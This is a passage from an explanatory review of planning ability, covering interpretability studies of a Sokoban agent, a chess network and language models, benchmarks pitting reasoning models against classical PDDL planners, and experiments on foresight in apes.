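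More systematic evidence comes from giving the agent extra time. The researchers made it stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. With each round, the plan they read out matched the agent's later moves more closely. They also found that, during training, the agent started to solve more levels with extra time at about the stage when its plans became readable. This suggests planning, because an agent relying on fixed habits would benefit little from extra time. The agent also formed plans in levels unlike any from its training, such as levels with additional boxes or with walls that appeared partway through.

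Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it took the short one. To change this, they used the weights that a probe had learned for an answer as a pattern to add to the activations for a square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers added the "never" pattern to squares on the short path and a direction pattern to the square where the long path began. When they did this in the final layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time. Random patterns of similar size worked 27.8% of the time. In another 200 levels, the researchers tried to make the agent push a box to its target by a longer route. This worked 80.6% of the time in the final layer, against 4.1% for random patterns. In the first layer, it worked only 56.2% of the time, against 31.5% for random patterns.

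The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest by itself, and the agent then followed it. This suggests that they were changing a plan and not mainly blocking a path, even though they repeated the "never" pattern at every step. It is strong evidence that the agent meets their third condition for planning, that its plans influence what it does.

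Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning with a different kind of network and with a simplified version of Pac-Man. In both games, though, a plan is easy to represent as marks on a grid. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment without that kind of structure.

### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its neural network without the tree search. The network processes a position once and picks a move, yet it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to match the moves that a tree search had preferred, so it learned from the search's results but not its individual steps, whereas the Sokoban agent had no search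 to learn from.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Before Leela had made the first move, a probe could predict with 92% accuracy where the piece would land on the third move, which is Leela's next move after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

They then tested whether Leela was using this information. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position, for example by removing one piece, so that Leela rated the original solution lower. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original one. Doing this for the landing square of the third move had an effect like lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had an effect closer to a drop from 50% to 37%. They also deleted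 a single connection, out of roughly 1.5 million, that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this had almost as large an effect as copying the landing square's activations.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh, which would be Leela's own fourth move. The seventh seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz also found evidence that Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often switched Leela's move to the other.

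However, Leela doesn't always play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Leela still showed signs of lookahead, and disrupting them still made the correct move less likely. But the later layers favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

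A failed test is therefore poor evidence that a network can't plan. The apes that kept turning the paddle with food on it may have had a similar problem, knowing what to do but unable to resist the more obvious action. With Leela, though, researchers could find the solution inside the network.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could write a rhyming poem by improvising until the end of each line and then looking for a word that rhymes. It could also choose the rhyming word first and then write a line that ends with it.

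Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a word or sound. At the line break, before the model had started the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They could also make it much more likely to end the line with "green", a word from another poem. These changes had an effect only at the line break, which suggests that the model chose its rhyme there.

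The rabbit couplet is good evidence that a language model can plan a line of verse, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues present the couplet as one of their successes, and they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, since it gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

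Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea into a definition with two conditions. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that does both of the following:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, and not merely as the next token.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

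Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reaches the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it isn't planning backward. Requiring backward planning as well rules out cases like this, where a model has an answer ready but does nothing to lead up to it.

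The simplest case of real planning in Hanna and Ameisen's tests is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because the word after that will be "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). The two smallest models always wrote "a". Of the models whose circuits they studied, only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

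In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger made it much more likely, even in mid-sized models that had got the answer wrong. Hanna and Ameisen report the same kind of planning in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to work out the number before it can choose between "is" and "are". They use this to answer the objection that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit and have nothing to plan, although in both examples the model plans only one word ahead.

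The Qwen models did much less planning in couplets. The largest model studied this way found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, this model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it was planning forward. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each new line and found that the remaining words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original line's wording did. The models seem to have stored a rhyming sound without building the line around it. Occasionally, the larger ones did build a short phrase, such as "in the night", around its last word.

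In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Claude's ending. But the features for "habit" had no effect until the model reached the last word, so it had apparently improvised. The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. One program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1. Features for "1" were already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. Across the 60 programming tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

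Two models can write equally good rhymes even if only one of them plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have run out of simpler ways to predict text, which would explain why planning appears first in larger models and for common patterns. All the models in these studies are small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about how far ahead the largest models plan a sentence.

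### A puzzle that can't be solved by shortcuts

Poems are a poor way to measure planning depth, because nobody knows how many steps a rhyme takes. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a puzzle with an adjustable number of steps. The puzzle is a *star graph*, which has a starting point with k branches, each a chain of m points. The model is given the links between points and has to name the first step toward a target at the end of one branch.

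With three branches of three points each, a graph might consist of the chains 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0, all starting at 7. Suppose the model sees the links in this order:

5–1, 3–6, 7–2, 1–8, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 2–9, 7–3

If the target is 8, the model can work backward. The only link to 8 comes from 1, the other link to 1 comes from 5, and 5 is next to the start, so the answer is 5. A model that picked one of the start's neighbours at random would be right a third of the time.

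The branches are all the same length, and each of the three possible first steps appears in exactly two links. Nothing near the start reveals the answer, so the model has to follow the chain. Xu and colleagues use m, the length of the branch, as the depth of planning. They exclude branches of two points because the answer in those is the point linked to the target.

The model must answer immediately, without writing any intermediate steps, so it has to do all the tracing in a single pass through its layers. The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and showed it only the correct first step. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, wasn't available for this kind of training, so they turned off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt.

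| Model and conditions | Greatest depth with better-than-chance results |
|---|---|
| Tiny network (1.6 million parameters), trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained further on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | 7 |
| Trained language models, tested on deeper graphs than they had trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the backward steps | 20 (the deepest tried) |

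Xu and colleagues used a lenient standard for these depths. They counted a depth as reached if a model did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches, even if it still made many mistakes. Depth was also a much bigger obstacle than the size of the graph. The large models could handle ten branches, which the tiny network couldn't, but none of the models trained on the puzzle could learn to solve a graph of just 13 points if it had two branches of six points each.

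### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Oddly, the models could solve graphs that they couldn't learn from. Models trained on graphs six, seven or eight steps deep never found the strategy and did no better than guessing. But models that had trained successfully on shallower graphs could apply the same strategy to graphs up to eight steps deep.

The reason is probably that training rewards only a complete solution. A model first learns to name any neighbour of the start, which brings it up to chance. To do better on a six-step graph, it has to trace the whole chain. Tracing three links back from the target would solve a three-step graph, but on a six-step graph it only reaches the middle of the branch, and the model's answer is still no better than a guess. Training therefore doesn't reinforce this partial ability.

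This also explains why earlier researchers got much better results. In experiments cited by Xu and colleagues, Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and the networks planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single pass. Each extra step requires only one more round of the same operation, so a network that can solve three-step problems needs to learn very little to solve four-step ones. Teaching the steps explicitly also works, and models trained on written backward steps needed only 20 rounds of training updates to solve twenty-step graphs.

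The trained models were still limited in how far they could carry out a strategy. When they went wrong on deeper graphs, they often named a point that was on the correct branch but too far from the start. This accounted for 95% of the mistakes of one 7-billion-parameter model, which had apparently traced the correct branch back toward the start but stopped too soon.

It is unclear how much this ceiling matters for large language models in general. Their ordinary training includes problems of every difficulty, which is closer to Saparov's mixture than to graphs of a single depth. Real problems also tend to contain hints along the way, which star graphs lack. But GPT-5.4 had ordinary training and still got no further than seven steps. The star-graph results don't cover the stronger models released since March 2026, so seven is only a lower bound for current models.

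Giving a network more rounds of internal computation may help it plan. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares models that answer graph problems directly with models that first run extra hidden steps. The direct models' accuracy depended heavily on how many links led into each candidate answer, a cue unrelated to the correct path. The models with hidden steps relied on this cue much less, and their activations contained intermediate results of a search. The Sokoban agent also planned better with more rounds.

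### Do models solve the problem before they write?

A model that writes out its reasoning could in principle have planned everything in advance. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the star graphs, used probes to check whether a model's internal activations already contained the final answer before it wrote out its reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 kinds of task, which they had also used to train the smaller model.

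In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. As the specially trained model counted through the sequence in writing, the probe's accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, and it rose above 90% only when the model reached the last digit. On easier questions, the probe could sometimes predict the answer early, but this seemed to reflect a rough initial estimate rather than a worked-out solution.

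These results make it likely that the written steps helped produce the answer, at least on the counting task. They are weaker evidence about planning, because a plan doesn't have to include the answer. Someone can plan to count the digits one by one without knowing what the total will be.

### How these depths compare with apes and people

Planning seven steps in a star graph doesn't make GPT-5.4 a better planner than a chimpanzee that looks one level ahead in a maze, because the maze demands more at each step. In the graph, the model can trace a single chain back from the target, and every link is in the prompt. The chimpanzee has to predict where a pellet will fall, and at each level it can push the pellet in either of two directions. The faint trace of a seventh move found in Leela isn't comparable with either result, because a chess player has to allow for an opponent.

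The Sokoban agent is the closest match for the apes in the maze. Both have the whole layout in view, and both can make a wrong move that they can't undo. The agent plans complete routes for several boxes, which is well beyond what the untrained apes managed. But it had 250 million moves of practice, while the apes had none. Even Julia, the chimpanzee that learned to trace long routes, had only 2,215 trials.

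The evidence that the Sokoban agent has a plan is also better than the evidence for any of the apes. Researchers have read the agent's plan, changed it and watched the agent carry out the new one, and nobody has done anything like this with a chimpanzee.

People who could take their time would find star graphs easy, since they could follow the links with a finger. The test is unusual because it allows the model only one pass through a fixed number of layers, a limit that people planning silently don't have. A language model that has to answer at once is more like a person who has to answer at a glance, though models can get more time by writing their steps down.

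## Planning by written reasoning when the rules are given

Language models can exceed the depth limits of latent planning by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The best evidence of how well they plan this way comes from problems with complete and exact rules, because a program can check every answer. In 2023 the leading models failed most of these problems, even with only five blocks to stack. The best model tested since then solved slightly more problems in a far harder set than any of three specialised planning programs did.

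### What a formal planning problem contains

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A problem has objects, a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "B is on the table". Each action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before the planner can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it adds and deletes. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the action leads to the state

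s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In other words, take away the facts that the action deletes, then put in the ones it adds.

In Blocksworld, the most popular example, a robot arm rearranges blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another. The arm can pick up a block from the table only if the arm is empty and the block has nothing on top of it. Afterward, the arm is holding the block, so it is no longer true that the arm is empty, that the block is on the table, or that the block is clear to be picked up.

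A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. A program called VAL checks this and can identify the first step that fails, so nobody has to judge whether a plan sounds sensible. But the format gives the planner a complete world model, so it tests only sequential planning.

Even with three blocks, a planner that works on one subgoal at a time may have to undo the first to achieve the second. Suppose C sits on A, B is on the table, and the subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C". If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", A ends up at the bottom of the tower, and the planner has to take B and C off before it can move A.

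The shortest plan starts work on one subgoal, completes the other, and then returns to the first:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A planner that completed "A on B" first would need ten actions, and one that completed "B on C" first and then "A on B" would need fourteen. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and it shows that a list of sensible subgoals is not enough to make a plan.

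### The argument that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University made the best-known case that language models can't plan. They divided planning into two jobs: knowing which actions are available and what they do, and putting those actions in an order in which none interferes with another. They accepted that language models learn a great deal about actions from text, but argued that ordering actions requires searching through many combinations, which these models couldn't do.

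On this view, the plans that impressed people mostly needed only the first ability. The steps of a wedding plan rarely interfere with each other, and a reader will forgive gaps. If a person keeps pointing out mistakes until the plan works, that person may be doing the planning, just as Clever Hans's questioners were doing the sums that the horse seemed to do.

The early results supported them. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that only about 3% of the plans from GPT-3 and similar models worked. Later that year, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues published a larger study under the same main title, with 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of them when given only the rules and the problem. An example with every step explained raised this only to 214. GPT-4 solved at most 28 of 200 problems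 about delivering packages by truck and plane. GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600 Blocksworld problems even after further training on Blocksworld plans.

Valmeekam and colleagues changed the names in the planning problems they gave GPT-4 but left the rules as they were. They replaced "pick up" with "attack", "unstack" with "feast" and "hand empty" with "harmony". This makes no difference to a planning program, which uses names only as labels. GPT-4 had solved 210 problems with the original names, but it solved only one with the new names and none when the names were random strings. The researchers concluded that the model had been matching patterns learned from ordinary language, since reasoning from the stated rules should still work when the names change.

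The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each. Of these, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, though the task didn't require it. That is a success rate of 78%, compared with 35% for GPT-4. But the participants saw only the ordinary names, so the study doesn't show how much scrambling the names would hurt human performance. People might well find the problems harder if an action were called "feast".

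The group still recommended using language models to suggest plans, with other programs checking or repairing them. In one test, GPT-4 received error reports from the plan checker VAL for up to 15 rounds on 50 Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, and it then solved 41. With scrambled names, it solved only 5 of 50.

All this was a fair description of the models of 2023, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what such models could learn. Companies began training models to produce long written reasoning, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 problems in the Blocksworld part of PlanBench, the group's own benchmark, according to *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026). For a while, planning programs still did better than models on harder problems. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*,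 tested nine models on 93 problems of five kinds. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning, solved 63.4%, while the planning program Fast Downward solved all but two problems. All the models struggled to plan for a robot bartender and a robot that tidies a house.

### Models against planning programs

The largest change appears in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers took eight kinds of problem, or *domains*, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that models couldn't have seen the answers. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

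Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. For comparison, they ran three planning programs with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task: LAMA, a common standard, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Scorpion Maidu solved the most tasks of the three.

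| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor with several robots | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: carry passengers in an elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
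| Rovers: collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their targets | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best planning program, and GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA, which solved 204. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Better prompts can't explain this progress, because every model got the same prompt.

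However, Gemini's lead depends heavily on which domains are in the set. It solved 21 more Childsnack tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and without that domain it would have been ten tasks behind. The planning programs also have different strengths, and running all three on every task would have solved at least 253. Gemini did best where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. It solved only 16 Rovers tasks, compared with LAMA's 34, and only a third of the Sokoban tasks.

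Models can now produce very long plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and one GPT-5 plan for the elevator task had 1,729. Keeping track of that many steps is impressive, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 looked 1,729 steps ahead. An elevator that carries passengers one at a time needs four actions for each passenger, and the largest task had 470 passengers, so a simple routine can produce a plan of well over a thousand steps.

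Gemini's reasoning in Blocksworld often followed a similar routine of moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This routine always avoids the three-block trap, because nothing it builds is ever in the way, and it needs at most four actions per block. On the three-block problem, it also gives the shortest plan. Using a method that makes search unnecessary is a good way to plan, and people do it too, but it means that a solved task isn't always evidence of much lookahead.

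The models also took far more time than the planning programs and, according to Corrêa and colleagues, used orders of magnitude more energy. The programs ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips.

### What happens when the names are scrambled now

Corrêa and colleagues repeated all 360 tasks with random strings in place of the names of objects, actions and facts. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks than before, and DeepSeek-R1 solved about two-fifths fewer, falling from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, which was still nearly as many as Scorpion Maidu, a planner that the new names can't affect.

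Scrambling results therefore no longer support the claim that the best model relies on pattern matching. If a sharp drop in performance on scrambled tasks was evidence of pattern matching, the lack of one should count as some evidence of reasoning from the rules. But meaningful names still help. Gemini wrote much more reasoning for the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved slightly fewer of them.

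One confound is that a model may recognise a familiar puzzle under its new names and use what it learned about it in training. In its reasoning, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With scrambled names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains. The drop should have been much larger in the second group if recognition were the main reason for its success.

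This comparison is reassuring but not decisive, because a model could use a familiar pattern without naming it. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) also note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's interface provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The full reasoning could therefore mention a puzzle that the summary leaves out.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went further than changing names and turned Blocksworld into a problem about detaching and attaching points in a graph, with no mention of blocks, towers or a table. Gemini 3 Pro still found valid plans for problems with dozens of goal blocks, though it began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently beyond 150. It did somewhat better on the ordinary version. Its success on the graph version is hard to explain if the model was only recalling stock phrases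 about blocks.

### Tower of Hanoi and the problem of long answers

While models were improving on PDDL tasks, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that several reasoning models failed on harder versions of four simple puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. With n disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time with five disks but almost never with eight or more. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

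Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test did not distinguish reasoning from typing out the answer. The models had to list every move, and some stopped partway with remarks such as "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen's test was preliminary, with too few trials for exact figures.

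The length of the answer can't explain all the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the models had room for at least 12 disks, yet most failed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on puzzles with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at about eight disks.

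The models did make mistakes, but probably not because they couldn't find a plan. When Shojaee and colleagues gave them the full procedure for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same point as they had without it. This resembles the star graph results, where models that had learned the right strategy stopped too soon when applying it.

The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the answer. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks on 73% of attempts, but with eight disks on only 8%. A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

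The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can follow a known procedure for hundreds of steps without losing its place. It isn't a good test of finding a plan, because the solution is in many textbooks and a model that writes the correct program may have memorized it.

River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, is more informative. Pairs of people, each an actor and an agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues took the models' failures as further evidence of collapse. But as Lawsen pointed out, six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, so many of the tasks had no solution. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs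 in a boat for three. The difficulty depended much more on how few workable sequences there were than on how many moves they took.

### Sliding tiles

The 8-puzzle is a better test of finding a plan than the Tower of Hanoi. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. It has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and the hardest takes 31 moves. No fixed sequence of moves solves them all, and putting one tile in place often means moving another out of place, as with the three blocks.

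Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 of these puzzles without letting them run code. GPT-5, with written reasoning, solved 30% under the best of three kinds of prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle at most and usually failed by making an illegal move, which suggests that it had lost track of the board. The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts, each starting from the last legal position, and told them what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. This raised GPT-5's success rate to 68%, but it took an average of 24 minutes per solved puzzle.

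In a final experiment, Schepanowski and Ling tried to separate planning from keeping track of the board. At each turn, a program showed the model the current board and a list of the legal moves, then made the move the model chose. None of the models solved any puzzle. GPT-5 went back to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

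This setup removed one burden but left the model with no record of where it had already been or what it had planned to do next, because each request contained only the board, the legal moves and the previous move. A person who forgot everything after each move would also be likely to go in circles. Still, a planner that could solve the puzzle from any position wouldn't need a record, so the failures do count against the models, though they could come from either weak planning or losing the plan between moves.

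Older models also did worse when acting one step at a time in a different test, even when they could keep track of what they had done. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used 50 tasks in five domains. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable ones when it wrote out a whole plan, but only 40% when it took one action at a time. An agent acting step by step could have written a full plan first and then carried it out, so this should never have been harder. Most failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions didn't hold. The agents could check the current state at any point, but did so before only 7% of their actions.

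### What newer models do better

The Tower of Hanoi and 8-puzzle results come from 2025 models, and the doubts they raised about long answers look less serious now. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce shortest plans for Blocksworld tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. When its plans worked, its reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan. This fits a model that works through the task one block at a time and keeps track as it goes, which is roughly what the earlier models failed to do with the Tower of Hanoi disks.

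Progress on puzzles with few workable sequences of moves is harder to judge. GPT-5 did poorly on the 8-puzzle, yet it solved more than half of the 360 planning tasks in the same year. Its weakness seems to be problems where moves interfere with each other and no simple routine avoids the interference. The low Sokoban scores also fit this explanation. The models' poor results on Rovers are hard to explain, because the planning programs handle it well. Coordinating up to 29 rovers may just require keeping track of many details.

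A model with access to a computer can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a search program, which would solve any 8-puzzle almost at once. Schepanowski and Ling ruled this out because they wanted to measure what models can do by themselves. The restriction makes sense for a comparison with people planning in their heads, though it is artificial for someone who only needs a working plan.

### Shortest plans, time and quantities

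Finding a valid plan is often much easier than finding the shortest one. In Blocksworld, it's easy to take every tower apart block by block, but the shortest plan may require leaving some towers partly standing, and deciding which ones can take a lot of search. Corrêa and colleagues say planning programs still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans, and their own tests didn't reward short plans.

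At first sight, Bohnet and colleagues seem to disagree. They report that Gemini 3 Pro follows the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision", while both of the planning programs they used soon fail. But their standard tasks have an unusually simple structure, with no more than one goal block in each tower. The length of the shortest plan is then

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

where T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Each block in the way costs two actions to remove, and each goal block after the first costs two to put in place. In one of their examples, one goal block lies under seven others and a second lies under three, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. A planner that simply digs out the goal blocks and stacks them will find it without comparing any alternatives.

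Even here, Gemini's results were weaker than the description suggests. When the number of goal blocks increased, about 58% of its plans were valid, but it found a shortest plan for only 21% of the tasks. With two goal blocks in each tower, digging out one could affect the other. Gemini still solved about 58% of these tasks, but it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The planning programs had only 60 seconds per task, so their failures are weak evidence of what they could do in the half hour that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

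There is even less evidence about plans that involve time or quantities, such as actions that overlap or a limited supply of fuel. Corrêa and colleagues left both out and describe them as open challenges. In one of the domains that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used, each computer server has a maximum load, and the older models did no worse overall on the new domains than on the classic ones. But no problem in the server domain needed more than eight actions, so this is weak evidence.

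Models may also fail to notice that a task has no solution. In the same study, the older models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also cite a finding that o1-preview recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems, though it had solved nearly all the possible ones in PlanBench. Neither result covers current models. A model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists, which a planning program can sometimes do.

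### How people would do on the same tasks

There seem to be no human results for tasks as large as those in the 360-task set. On problems with at most five blocks, 11 of 50 people failed to give a valid plan, although some may have misunderstood the instructions. With 477 blocks described in a jumbled list, a person could use the same routine as Gemini and clear everything onto the table, but the plan could take more than 1,900 actions, and one wrong block would make it invalid. Few people would complete it without a mistake.

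Paper would help people, since they could write down each new state instead of holding it in memory. Comparing models with people who use paper is also fairest, because written reasoning gives a model much the same help. On large tasks with a simple routine, the best models very probably outperform people working by hand, if only because models can keep going for so long.

People may still do better on small puzzles in which the pieces block each other. They normally solve these with the pieces in front of them, so they can see the layout and try each move before choosing the next, but the models in the 8-puzzle study got the board as a list of numbers. To find out whether people or models plan better, researchers would have to give people the same list and ask for every move in advance.

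## Acting now for a need that comes later

In the planning problems so far, the planner had its goal from the start. People also prepare for goals they don't have yet. Someone who has just eaten a large lunch can still buy food for tomorrow. *Foresight* is acting now for a need that the planner will not feel until later.

In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis proposed that no animal other than humans can act now for a need that comes later, an idea they called the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, quote their claim that other animals are "bound to a present that is defined by their current motivational state". On this view, a chimpanzee could work out how to get food when it was hungry but could not put food aside for the evening when it was full.

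People can also find it hard to plan for future needs. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) mentions experiments in which people had to plan for a need that differed from their current one, for example after eating their fill of a particular food. Those who best remembered small details of past events had more trouble setting aside their current state.

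A direct test has to separate what an animal wants now from what it will want later. Most experiments with apes test the easier question of whether an ape prepares for an opportunity that is out of sight. Wolfgang Köhler suggested the basic design in the 1920s, with food in one room, the means of getting it in another, and access to the two rooms at different times. Researchers call these experiments "spoon tests", after a story in which a girl dreams that she can't eat the pudding at a party because she has no spoon, and takes a spoon to bed the next night. An ape can pass a spoon test while wanting the food the whole time, so passing doesn't refute the hypothesis.

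### Saving a tool overnight
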